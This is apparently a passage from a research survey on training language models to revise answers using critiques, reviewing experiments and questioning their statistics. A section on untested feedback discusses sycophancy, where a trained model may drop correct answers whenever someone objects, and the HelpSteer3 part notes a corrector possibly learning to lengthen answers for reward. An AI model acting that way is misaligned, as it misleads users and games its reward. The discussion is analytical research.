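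MulFeRL's results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The student, Qwen3-4B, reached 61.2% with ordinary training. With MulFeRL, it reached 61.3% when a smaller model gave the advice, 65.6% when a frozen copy of the student did, and 68.4% when GPT-4o did. The frozen copy's result fits RL2F's finding that a teacher need not be stronger than its student.

In Critique-GRPO, the model revises its failed attempts using critiques, then trains on some of the revisions along with its original answers. The method gives extra weight to tokens in successful revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write by itself. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% on eight tests without feedback, compared with 41.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The average counts small tests as heavily as large ones, so 2.5 points of the 5.9-point gain come from one competition where the difference was 8 questions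 out of 40. When Li and colleagues reran both methods and averaged five runs, the gain was 3.3 points.

Only part of the gain depends on the content of the critiques. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version whose only critique was that the solution was incorrect, and it reached 44.6%. Detailed critiques added about 2.5 points to that. With Qwen3-8B, the model's own critiques worked about as well (68.1%) as those from an outside critic (68.3%).

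Before training with critiques, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could use three kinds of feedback on questions it had failed. The results are more informative about this than their final scores. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. When told only that it was wrong, it corrected its solutions to 7.1% of these questions. When also given the right final answer, it corrected 6.9%. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55.4%.

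The model and the questions were the same throughout, so the content of the feedback made the difference. The model wasn't simply copying answers, since giving it the answer didn't help. It had also never trained on critiques, so a corrector can evidently have a good deal of the ability to use them before any of the training in this section. The experiment doesn't show whether a critique supplied new steps of the solution or only pointed to the faulty one.

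### Untested feedback and the risk of sycophancy

Neither RL2F's tests nor the main experiments of Cook and colleagues give the trained student an empty, irrelevant or false comment. Song and colleagues note that a model rewarded over several turns might learn to ignore the feedback.

They came closest to checking this by telling some students during training only whether the previous answer was correct. Students trained with full critiques usually did better, including on second answers. But each student trained on only one kind of feedback, so the comparison shows which kind trains students better and doesn't test how a trained student would react if the feedback changed.

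Li and colleagues gave their trained student critiques at test time on a set of science and mathematics questions. The student stayed ahead of the other models over several rounds, but its first answers were already better, so the lead alone doesn't show that it used critiques better. They also describe MulFeRL as fairly robust to the source of its feedback, a claim mainly about how well training works with a weaker critic.

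Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training a model to use feedback could also make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with people even when they are wrong. They leave the question for further study, but the design of RL2F gives some reason for concern. The teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so the student is never penalized for giving up its answer at every objection, and it never practices defending a right answer.

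In conversations with people, by contrast, the feedback may include objections to right answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user objects to all 20 wrong answers and to 40 of the right ones. Two thirds of the objections are mistaken. If the model changes its answer after every objection, it will correct at most 20 wrong answers and may make up to 40 right ones wrong.

One published conversation is more reassuring, because the student checks the teacher's objection instead of sycophantically accepting it. The teacher objects to the term −2y in an equation the student derived. The student first writes that its equation seems correct, and agrees with the teacher only after it changes the scale of the problem, derives the equation again, and finds that the term drops out.

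In that case, though, the teacher was right. RL2F's teachers are always right that an answer is wrong, but their explanations can mislead, as the second comment to the original model in the earlier example did. Training may therefore reward a student for checking explanations while teaching it never to doubt a teacher who says its answer is wrong. If so, the trained model would be hard to mislead about where its mistake is, but it would easily accept a false claim that it had made one.

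The closest experimental evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose code models became more likely to follow incorrect tests after training on correct ones. Including some incorrect feedback in the training largely prevented this. A similar remedy for RL2F would be to have the teacher sometimes object to a correct answer and to reward the student for keeping it.

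## Experiments that withhold, swap or control for the feedback

An experimenter can test whether a corrector uses feedback by changing only the feedback f and keeping the model and draft fixed, as Gehring and colleagues did with their RLEF code models. The test needs many drafts because a model that samples its words at random will write different revisions even from identical feedback.

How to interpret a change in the repair rate depends on what replaces the real critique. Suppose a corrector repairs 55 of 100 wrong drafts when each comes with its own critique, 32 when each comes with the fixed message "This answer is wrong", and 20 with no feedback. Of the 35 repairs that the real critiques add, 12 come from learning that the draft failed and 23 from the rest of the critique. If the corrector instead receives a critique of a different draft and again repairs 32, the tone and length of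 a critique make no difference by themselves. If it repairs only 10, the irrelevant critique is misleading it, which also shows that its revisions depend on the critique's content. A false critique, written for the draft being revised but asking for the wrong change, tests how far the corrector will follow incorrect feedback.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* applies most of these conditions to writing tasks. The same Qwen3-8B model revises the same drafts with the same prompt and settings. The evaluation counts every revision, not only those a judge preferred, so the results include any harm done by bad critiques.

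Experimenters can also swap critiques during training and leave them out of the test. This shows what a model learns from critiques, but not how it responds to one.

### Revising with and without a critique

Saunders and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with correctors trained on human-written data. Their labelers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages, as well as critiques and revisions, mostly of model-written summaries. The researchers fine-tuned five models of increasing ability on all the tasks together. Each model could then summarize, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary with or without a critique.

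In the test, each model wrote a draft summary and then tried to improve it in one of three ways. It revised the draft using its own critique, revised it without a critique, or wrote eight new summaries and kept the one it judged least likely to be flawed. A model could keep its draft if it judged the revision to be worse. The researchers measured how often the result beat the original draft.

The smallest models gained little or nothing from revising, either directly or from a critique. When they had to submit a revision, the ones based on critiques were exceptionally bad. Larger models improved their drafts both ways, and the improvement grew with model size. Revising from a critique beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Choosing from more critiques seemed to produce better revisions, though the results were noisy. This is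 the study's best sign that the critique's content mattered, because the critique improved while the model and the draft stayed the same.

Direct revision can also benefit from extra samples. When a large model wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one it judged least flawed, it did about as well as when it revised from the best of eight critiques, and possibly better.

Two things probably made direct revision such a strong baseline. First, the critic and the corrector were the same model, so the critique contained nothing that the corrector couldn't in principle have worked out itself. Second, most drafts had flaws. Labelers found something to criticize in over 85% of the weakest models' summaries and a little under 70% of the strongest models'. An instruction to improve the draft was therefore usually right, and a critique added little by confirming that something was wrong.

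The models could also recognize flaws that they couldn't describe. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries: using the model's own judgment of which was flawed, or using people's ratings of how serious the model's critiques were. On the summarization task, the model's own judgment gave better results, and the gap didn't shrink as models grew. Unlike picking the best critique, picking the best of eight finished revisions uses this ability to recognize flaws. A model given the best critique may also misapply it when revising.

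A critic with information the corrector lacks could have a larger advantage. Labelers found human critiques substantially more helpful than the models', but the comparison of revision methods used only the models' critiques.

All these comparisons measure whether the revision is better, not whether it makes the requested change. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) tests for the requested change using 551 flawed responses, each with a detailed critique and a vague one. ChatGPT wrote both critiques from the same correct description of the error. Trained models revised the responses using each critique, and the researchers checked whether the revisions followed it. They concluded that the models followed critiques well and that future work should focus on writing better ones.

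They also checked whether revisions based on the vague critique happened to satisfy the detailed one. This control is useful because a corrector shouldn't get credit for following an instruction it would have carried out anyway. If revisions satisfied the detailed request equally often with either critique, the extra detail made no difference.

### Swapping critiques during training

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, used critiques only in training. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, writes an answer, and a 70-billion-parameter teacher writes a critique and then a refined answer. The student learns to produce the refined answer from the problem, its own answer and the critique. At test time, it receives only the problem and writes a single answer.

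To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers made three training sets from about 10,000 problems, with the same student answers and refined answers but different critiques. The first set had the original critiques, which address the student's actual error. The second had real critiques of unrelated problems. The third repeated one message, that the answer was incorrect and the student should review and correct it. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs, with the untrained student included for comparison.

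| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| Specific but irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Untrained student | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 | 85.3 |

On the three harder tests, relevant critiques did best and irrelevant ones worst. Only the wording of the critiques differed between the sets, so the student must have used their content during training. But relevant critiques beat the generic message by only about two of the 40 questions on AMC23, one of the 30 on AIME, and 7 or 8 of the 500 on MATH-500. Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test questions. The gap of about five questions between relevant and irrelevant critiques on AMC23 is somewhat stronger evidence.

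There was no effect on GSM8K. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain that the student was already near its ceiling there, but the teacher scored 96.1%, so higher scores were possible on the test. Training on any of the three sets did little to help the student with these easier problems.

The critiques therefore taught the student to answer some hard problems better at the first attempt. One plausible reason is that a relevant critique connects the student's mistake to the change in the refined answer, which makes it clearer what to learn, while an irrelevant critique suggests a false connection. Leaving out the critiques also made the student worse in a larger experiment with 100,000 problems. The paper reports drops of up to 114% on AMC23, which must be relative to the lower score. That would fit 15 right answers with critiques and 7 without.

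None of these scores measures the trained student's ability to revise from a critique. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give one example in which it receives a critique at test time. The task is to find the smallest positive integer divisible by five different primes, which is 2310. Given a nonsensical critique about the quadratic formula, the trained model solves the problem and the untrained one doesn't. Both solve it when given a sound critique. The researchers conclude that the trained model had learned to reject bad critiques, but a model that ignored every critique would also have solved the problem both times. A problem that the trained model couldn't solve alone would have been more informative.

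They draw a similar conclusion from another experiment, in which average scores were highest when half of the student answers in the training data were right. They suggest that this mixture teaches the model to evaluate critiques. But these tests included no critiques either, so the scores don't show how the model would respond to a bad one.

A less direct measurement suggests that training did make the model more sensitive to critiques. The researchers computed the gradient, which indicates how much further training on a refined answer would change the model's parameters. A smaller gradient roughly indicates that the model already gives the answer a high probability. Adding the critique to the problem and draft reduced the gradient by about 27% for the trained student and 14.6% for the untrained one. However, the two measurements may have used different problems, and predicting a teacher's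 refined answer is a different task from writing a good revision.

### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested how feedback affects a model's revisions. They paired 13 open models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, so that each model served as a student with every model as its teacher. The protocol resembles RL2F's and gives the student up to ten attempts at each problem. In the main experiment the teacher doesn't know the right answer, though in programming and ARC-AGI puzzles it sees an automatic report of what went wrong.

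The researchers compared this with two controls. In one, the student commented on its own answers. In the other, a plain retry, it received only an instruction to revise and correct its solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over students, with the gain since the first attempt in parentheses. The last column uses the best of the 13 teachers for each student.

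| Test | Plain retry | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Plain retry accounts for 43% to 56% of the gain with the best teacher. The best teacher adds 10 to 17 points beyond that. Some of this extra gain comes from choosing the best teacher on the same problems used to report the results. With about 500 problems, picking the highest of 13 scores could add three or four points even if the teachers were equally good.

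Even the plain retry gives some feedback. Each run stops as soon as an answer is right, so a request for another attempt implies that the last one was wrong. The comparison therefore measures what the comments add to this information. Because right answers are never revised, the experiment can't show whether comments would have led students to replace them with wrong ones.

Students' own feedback helped much less consistently. On Omni-MATH, six models solved more problems with their own comments than with plain retries, six solved fewer, and one did equally well. The ARC-AGI average overstates the benefit of self-feedback. Gemma4-31B got 53.3% of its first answers right in the self-feedback run but only 10.5% in the retry run, a difference that feedback can't explain because it comes after the first answer. This model accounts for nearly half of the 8.7-point gap in the average final score.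 Because the experiment didn't fully hold first answers constant, the gains from first to final answers are a better guide than the final scores.

Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher mattered more. Across all the pairs, the student's identity explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain, depending on the test, and the teacher's identity explained 1.3% to 12.4%. An appendix gives slightly different ranges. The researchers conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

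The figures don't fully support this conclusion, because the gain includes what a student achieves by retrying without feedback. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-27B gained 59.0 points with its best teacher and 49.6 from retries alone, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.0 and 14.3. Four-fifths of the difference between the two students' gains was therefore present without any comments from a teacher. Some of that may have had little to do with reasoning, since a large jump after the first attempt can come from fixing the format of the answer.

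The feedback-specific gain is a better measure. On Omni-MATH with the best teacher, it is 0.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 33.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. Students differ greatly in how much they gain from feedback, but some also need it less. GPT-OSS-120B solved 67.8% of the problems by retrying, which left fewer for a teacher to help with.

The teacher matters more when the student is held fixed. On average, a student's final score was 9 to 16 points higher with its best teacher than with its worst. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its own first attempt helped the student more.

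In a separate test with four Gemma models, the researchers varied whether the teacher had the right answer. Giving the teacher the answer raised the share of linguistic puzzles solved from 19.5% to 46.3%, but the share of ARC puzzles solved only from 36.2% to 40.8%. The benefit was also small in mathematics and programming. The linguistic result fits the rubric experiment by Yen and colleagues.

A language model checked comments on mathematics and linguistic puzzles for leaked solutions and flagged no more than 5% of any teacher's comments. But in one published conversation about an ARC puzzle, the teacher lists the exact rotation for each part of the pattern, so the student still has to build the grid but no longer has to discover the rule.

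Cupiał and colleagues didn't train any of these models as correctors, so their results describe the abilities that a training method such as RL2F could start from. The researchers leave open whether models trained to use feedback would show the same pattern.

### When nearly complete feedback fails

Models fail to correct some errors even when the critic has the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten attempts at problems from nine question sets. The models included three from the Llama family and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation, the correct answer and, where available, a full solution, and then wrote feedback. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

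The Llama models also worked with less informative feedback, which tests the effect of changing the content of f. In one condition, they were told only that the answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than in that condition. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it reached 96.5% with the fuller feedback, 10.6 points more. The researchers turned off random sampling for these models, so the first drafts should have been the same in both conditions. The difference on AIME was 8 problems out of 30, which is good evidence that the extra content mattered.

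The models still fell short of what Jiang and colleagues call target accuracy, an estimate of how they would score if they successfully applied all the feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% below this target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

To find out why errors remained, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the conversations with the two Claude models and judge whether the feedback was faulty or the solver had failed to incorporate clear, accurate feedback. Depending on the test and the model, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors to the solver. Human labels on a sample matched its judgments 96% of the time. Some of the error percentages are probably based on only a few problems. For example, the 85.7% for Claude with extended reasoning on GPQA would fit six errors out of seven.

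Jiang and colleagues call this category "feedback resistance," but it can include two failures. A model may stick to its answer despite the feedback, or it may try to follow the feedback but lack the skill. The multiple-choice questions provide evidence of the first. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that eliminated each rejected option would get every question right within four attempts. Llama-4-Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, reached 85.9% accuracy in ten attempts. The researchers found that models often returned to the same one or two options.

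Lack of skill may matter more in another task, multiplying five-digit numbers as if they were hexadecimal. No model got more than 20% right after ten attempts. A model could accept that a step was wrong and still make a mistake when redoing it.

The researchers tested several possible causes and remedies:

- **Confidence.** The probability a model gave to its first answer didn't predict whether it would eventually correct it on multiplication problems.
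- **Familiarity.** Questions about subjects with more Wikipedia views were neither consistently easier nor harder to correct.
- **Difficulty.** The number of reasoning steps had little relation to whether errors persisted. Different models also got stuck on different questions.
- **Repetition.** Making the output more random with each attempt helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but still left it below the target.

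Discarding old answers can help even a model that ignores the explanation, so part of the problem was repetition. The remaining causes are unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make models more receptive to feedback. They didn't train any models, so their results don't show whether a trained corrector would have the same weakness.

### A full test of a trained corrector

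To learn whether training teaches a corrector to use critiques, an experimenter would have to test it before and after training. Each version would revise the same drafts with a true critique, no critique, an irrelevant critique and a false one. The drafts should come from the original model, so that better first answers after training aren't mistaken for better revision. They should include both right and wrong answers, and revision should continue even when an answer is right.

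The table shows what different kinds of learning might look like, using invented numbers of repairs per 100 wrong drafts.

| Corrector | No critique | Irrelevant critique | True critique | False critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Has become better at the task | 35 | 35 | 55 | 30 |
| Tries harder after any comment | 20 | 35 | 55 | 30 |
| Uses critiques and trusts them | 20 | 20 | 60 | 5 |
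| Uses critiques and checks them | 20 | 20 | 60 | 18 |

With only true critiques, all four trained correctors look similar, improving by 15 to 20 repairs. The other conditions separate them. If R is the number of repairs, the improvement in using the content of critiques is

(R with true − R with irrelevant) after training − (R with true − R with irrelevant) before training.

This is 0 for the two correctors that have only become better at the task or try harder after comments, and 20 for the two that use critiques. The false critiques then show which of the two that use critiques checks whether a critique is correct. A further test would be to give the correctors false critiques of correct drafts.

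An irrelevant critique may mislead the model, so it is also useful to test the corrector with a generic message in place of the critique. Training another copy of the model for just as long without critiques would help separate the effect of the critiques from that of further training.

Existing studies cover different parts of this design. In the table, feedback includes test results and error messages as well as written critiques, and "true" feedback includes feedback that is only usually right.

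| Feedback at test time | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True | Klissarov and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Cupiał and colleagues; *Feedback Friction* | Klissarov and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Paul and colleagues; Saunders and colleagues |
| None | Cupiał and colleagues | Paul and colleagues, without a second attempt; Saunders and colleagues |
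| Irrelevant | Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, one published problem | Gehring and colleagues; Paul and colleagues, in part; Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, one published problem |
| False | Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |

The same model has to be tested under every feedback condition, so combining results from different studies isn't enough. Chen and colleagues come closest to this for false feedback. They gave the same code models both true and false test results, before and after training, but didn't include irrelevant feedback or a retry without feedback.

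Song and colleagues report that ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning improves the answers a model writes after a critique more than its first answers. They did not compare this with irrelevant critiques or a plain retry, so the model could have learned either to use critiques or simply to make better second attempts. A study of the human critiques in HelpSteer3 includes a condition without feedback.

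Trained correctors have been tested least on free-form critiques that are irrelevant or false. *REFINER* and RLEF tested irrelevant feedback after training, but used templates and error messages. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* shuffles free-form critiques but uses the same reviser throughout, so its comparison doesn't measure the effect of training a reviser. Among the studies in the table, the only free-form example is the nonsensical critique of the problem about five primes.

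## Tests with critiques written by people

Researchers can train a corrector on human critiques, pairing each critique with the revision it called for. They can also give human critiques to a trained corrector to test how it responds. A study may do only one of these. A corrector trained on human critiques may receive only machine-written ones in use, and a model that was never trained to revise may still respond well to a user's complaint.

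### Early correctors for queries, plans and summaries

Three early projects trained correctors on feedback from people and tested them on more of it. *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) corrects database queries. A user asks a question in English, and a program called a parser translates it into the query language SQL. The user sees the answer with a plain-language explanation of the query and, if something is wrong, types a correction. The corrector turns the correction into a list of edits, which another program applies to the query. The researchers trained the corrector first on 50,000 artificial corrections and then on 7,481 from people. They made the artificial ones by damaging correct queries and filling in templates based on phrases that people often used.

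The corrector fully fixed 41.2% of the wrong queries in the test set. A version trained without feedback fixed 19.8%, nearly half as many, because it could learn common parser mistakes from the question and the explanation alone. The full corrector sometimes made edits the user hadn't asked for. When a user asked it to remove the condition that the country is the USA from a query about Alton airport, it also removed the condition on the airport's name. Such edits account for 29% of its failures on queries with a single error.

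The corrector did worse with three newer parsers, fixing 28.0%, 22.7% and 21.3% of their wrong queries, with the lowest rate for the most accurate parser. The feedback was about as long as before and the queries had about as many errors, so Elgohary and colleagues suspect that errors are harder to locate in the more complex queries that good parsers get wrong. Alternatively, the corrector's knowledge of common mistakes, which accounted for much of its original score, may have been less useful with the new parsers. Running the version without feedback on these parsers would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

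The corrector in *Learning to Repair* revises plans for everyday goals, such as going to see an alligator. To get general feedback, the researchers asked crowdworkers to explain each mistake as they would to a five-year-old, which produced remarks such as "Get in a car before driving." The corrector has to work out which steps of the plan the remark applies to and how to change them. After training on 843 examples, T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) wrote exactly the same edit as the annotator in 38% of test cases, compared with 3.5% when trained without feedback.

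The measure explains part of this gap. In a sample of 30 plans, the researchers found about two mistakes per plan, so a corrector without feedback could fix a real mistake and still score zero because the annotator had a different one in mind. The comparison therefore tests whether the corrector makes the requested change, but is weak evidence about which plans were better. Exact matching also rejects good edits that are worded differently. About half of a sample of 50 failures were acceptable, which would put the true success rate near 70%.

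The researchers then gave the trained corrector irrelevant feedback, taken from a training plan with similar wording but a different mistake. Exact matches fell from 38% to 3%. Only the feedback had changed, so this is good evidence that the trained corrector used its content. Trained correctors have rarely been tested with irrelevant feedback in people's own words.

The corrector had a limited understanding of the critiques people wrote. When different people described the same mistake, it produced the same revision for each wording only about 60% of the time. One plan for going to a locker room included walking there twice, and the annotator wrote "you can't go where you already are." The corrector swapped the two steps instead of removing one.

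*Learning to Repair* also stores past feedback so that users don't have to repeat themselves. When a new plan closely resembles an old one, the system retrieves the old feedback and gives it to the corrector. The researchers tested this on a small set of 72 altered versions of earlier plans, for example with a train in place of a bus. The corrector made the expected edit for 12 plans (16.7%) with retrieved feedback, compared with 5 (6.9%) for the model without feedback and 16 (22.2%) when a person's feedback came with the plan.

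### Better summaries and requested changes

*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) presents DeFacto, a dataset in which people checked 2,561 machine-written summaries of news articles and found factual errors in 71% of them. For each summary with errors, an annotator explained the error, wrote an instruction for fixing it, and edited the summary. For example, one summary named the television series *Planet Earth II*, which the article never mentioned, and the instruction was to remove the name.

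The researchers trained correctors on 701 of the faulty summaries, with different kinds of feedback. Every trained version also received the article and the summary. The researchers measured how many words each revision shared with the annotator's edit, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. They also used an automatic score for factual consistency, which is whether the article supports the summary's claims. These are the results for T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model.

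| Feedback given to the corrector | Overlap with the annotator's edit | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 76.0 | 0.704 |
| None | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| Explanation | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| Instruction | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| Both | 89.2 | 0.911 |

The version without feedback achieved 63% of the total gain in factual consistency but only 8% of the gain in overlap. It had learned to make summaries more accurate, but not by making the changes that the annotators made. The share of the improvement attributed to feedback therefore depends on the metric, from about a third for factual consistency to nearly all for overlap.

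Neither measure is enough by itself. There are many ways to correct a summary, and when three people edited the same one, their versions had an average overlap of only 71.8. A corrector that isn't given the instruction is therefore unlikely to match one person's edit. An instruction may also contain the exact words needed in the edit. A corrector given the instruction but not the article still reached an overlap of 87.5, though its factual consistency was only 0.857.

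Explanations are the more interesting form of feedback because they describe what is wrong but leave the choice of edit to the corrector. Revisions based on explanations overlapped much less with the annotators' edits than those based on instructions, but they were almost as accurate. This suggests that the corrector could act on a description of an error without being told how to fix it.

### Human critiques in training only

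Human critiques used in training can also help a model that won't receive any critiques in use. Besides correctors that read human feedback, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write the feedback and then the edited summary, and it did better than a model trained to write only the edit. RL2F later used the same idea by training students to predict a teacher's comments.

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used human critiques to improve a model's first answers. They began with Python problems that the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen had failed to solve in every attempt. For each problem, a worker picked one of its wrong programs that looked easy to fix, described the mistake and how to fix it, and made the smallest repair that would pass the tests.

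In one problem, the program must sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The draft sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. The worker pointed out that the program must ignore negative numbers and zero, and repaired the draft by adding one line that filters them out. The critique describes the repair closely but contains no code.

Each example took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, and the researchers kept only 195 after checking them. They used some to train a copy of CodeGen as a corrector. The corrector then revised programs for other problems, using people's critiques of those programs, and the researchers kept the revisions that passed the tests. They trained another copy of CodeGen to write these revised programs directly from the problem descriptions.

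The final model, which receives no feedback, solved about 10 percentage points more of the test problems on the first try than the original CodeGen did. It also beat a model trained on the workers' own repairs. Like critique-guided distillation, the method uses critiques to produce better examples, and its main score doesn't measure how well any model responds to a critique.

Angelica Chen and colleagues tested whether the original CodeGen could use critiques written by people before any training on feedback. The model revised programs for problems it had never solved, with either the right critique or an unrelated one. A single revision passed the tests 2.0% of the time with the right critique and 0.4% with an unrelated one. With ten revisions per problem, at least one passed for 13.8% of problems with the right critique and 4.0% with an unrelated one. Even without training on feedback,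 a model of this size could therefore make some use of the critiques, though it usually failed. The corrector trained on these critiques still had trouble when one critique covered several bugs.

### HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected much more data of this kind at NVIDIA and trained both a critic and a corrector on it. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. They commented on chatbots' answers to open-ended requests, including some about science and code and some in 13 languages other than English. Each comment is 2 to 10 sentences long and begins with a verdict on how helpful the answer is. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept the three comments that agreed most. Other annotators then edited answers to follow the comments. The final dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

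When different people wrote the comments and made the edits, many early edits ignored the comments and addressed what the editor thought was wrong. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. Editors also had a reason to overlook serious problems, because fixing them took more work.

In one example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage," and the chatbot explained what destination weddings are. One commenter thought the item on unique experiences was unnecessary. The editor removed it, but also removed an item on the local economy and added advice about legal paperwork that nobody had asked for. Some of these additions might help a couple planning a wedding, but they make the edit a poor example of following feedback.

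The researchers used edits that ignored the feedback as negative examples. They found 3,274 answers that had both such an edit and a later one that followed the feedback. They also needed to discourage copying, because after supervised training on the good edits, the corrector returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training loss rewarded copying, as it can for any supervised corrector.

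They then trained a reward model on comparisons to score an edit that followed the feedback above both an edit that ignored it and the unchanged draft. They used these scores as the reward to train the corrector further with reinforcement learning, and it stopped returning unchanged drafts.

This reward is unusual among methods for training correctors because it depends directly on whether the revision follows the feedback. RLEF and RL2F reward a correct final answer, however the model reaches it. But a reward model can also learn simpler patterns from its examples, such as a preference for length. Edits that ignored the feedback made answers 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits made them 33 characters longer. The corrector may have learned partly to write more, since its revisions on one benchmark grew from an average of 2,284 characters to 2,614 after reinforcement learning.

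### What feedback added in HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues tested the system on drafts by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a strong open model at the time. At this stage, all critiques came from the trained critic instead of people. It wrote ten comments on each draft, and the corrector received up to three of those that found something to improve. The researchers also trained a corrector on the same edits without the feedback. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval are sets of user requests, and a language model judges the answers. The requests in Arena Hard are more difficult.

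| Version | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Corrector with feedback, supervised training only | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Corrector without feedback, supervised training only | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Corrector with feedback, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Drafting model revises its own answer with the same critic | 85.4 | 66.2 |

Removing the feedback lowered the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points and raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.0. The researchers conclude that feedback helps with difficult requests but not with simple ones. This is plausible, since a model can improve a simple answer without being told what is wrong, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals on Arena Hard run from 84.9 to 87.9 with feedback and from 83.1 to 85.9 without it. If the scores were independent, each difference would be a little under twice its standard error, so chance could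 explain either one.

The last row shows whether a trained corrector uses feedback better than an ordinary chatbot. With the same critic, the corrector scored 1.6 points higher than the drafting model on Arena Hard but 3.4 points lower on AlpacaEval. The corrector was built from a different Llama model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Another experiment kept the corrector fixed and varied the amount of useful feedback. Many of the critic's comments were mostly praise, so the researchers generated more comments and kept those containing words such as "however" and "lack." Increasing the number of useful comments from about 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. The intervals again overlap, but the result is consistent with the corrector using the content of the comments.

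The researchers also asked people to compare the original drafts with the output of the full system, which writes several drafts and selects the best revision. In 44 valid comparisons, people preferred the system's answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. All of these tests measured only which answer was better, mostly as judged by another model. They did not measure whether the revisions made the changes requested in the comments, which is what the corrector had learned to do.

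### Real users' complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such opinions can be a poor guide to the value of feedback. Besides running experiments with planted faults, they collected real complaints from people's conversations with chatbots. They kept complaints that should apply to anyone who asked the same question, such as those about factual errors, and removed those about personal taste. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, neither specially trained for the task, then revised 1,000 answers with and without the user's complaint.

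One model saw the complaint and judged whether each revision resolved it. In a separate test, a model saw the conversation and the two revisions, but not the complaint, and judged which revision was better. The table gives percentages.

| Result | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved with the complaint | 89 | 53 |
| Resolved without it | 70 | 26 |
| Judge prefers the revision made with the complaint | 32.5 | 35.0 |
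| Judge prefers the revision made without it | 55.4 | 51.8 |

Gemini resolved 19 percentage points more of the issues when given the complaint, and Qwen resolved 27 points more. Yet the judge preferred the revisions made without it. This preference could be reasonable if both revisions resolved the issue and the one made without the complaint was better written. The researchers therefore looked at cases in which only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue. The judge preferred that revision in 34.0% of 215 such cases for Gemini and 54.0% of 274 for Qwen.

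The figures for real complaints are less certain than they look, because people often disagreed with the model about whether an issue was resolved. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints. In a real complaint, a person may say only that something is wrong, so even a careful reader can't be sure what would resolve it. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases where the complaint hadn't been resolved, or where both revisions had resolved it.

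The planted faults are firmer evidence because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. When the judge compared an original answer with the same answer plus a fault, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse with Gemini's revisions, where it had to find the fault among many other changes. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more changes to style, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

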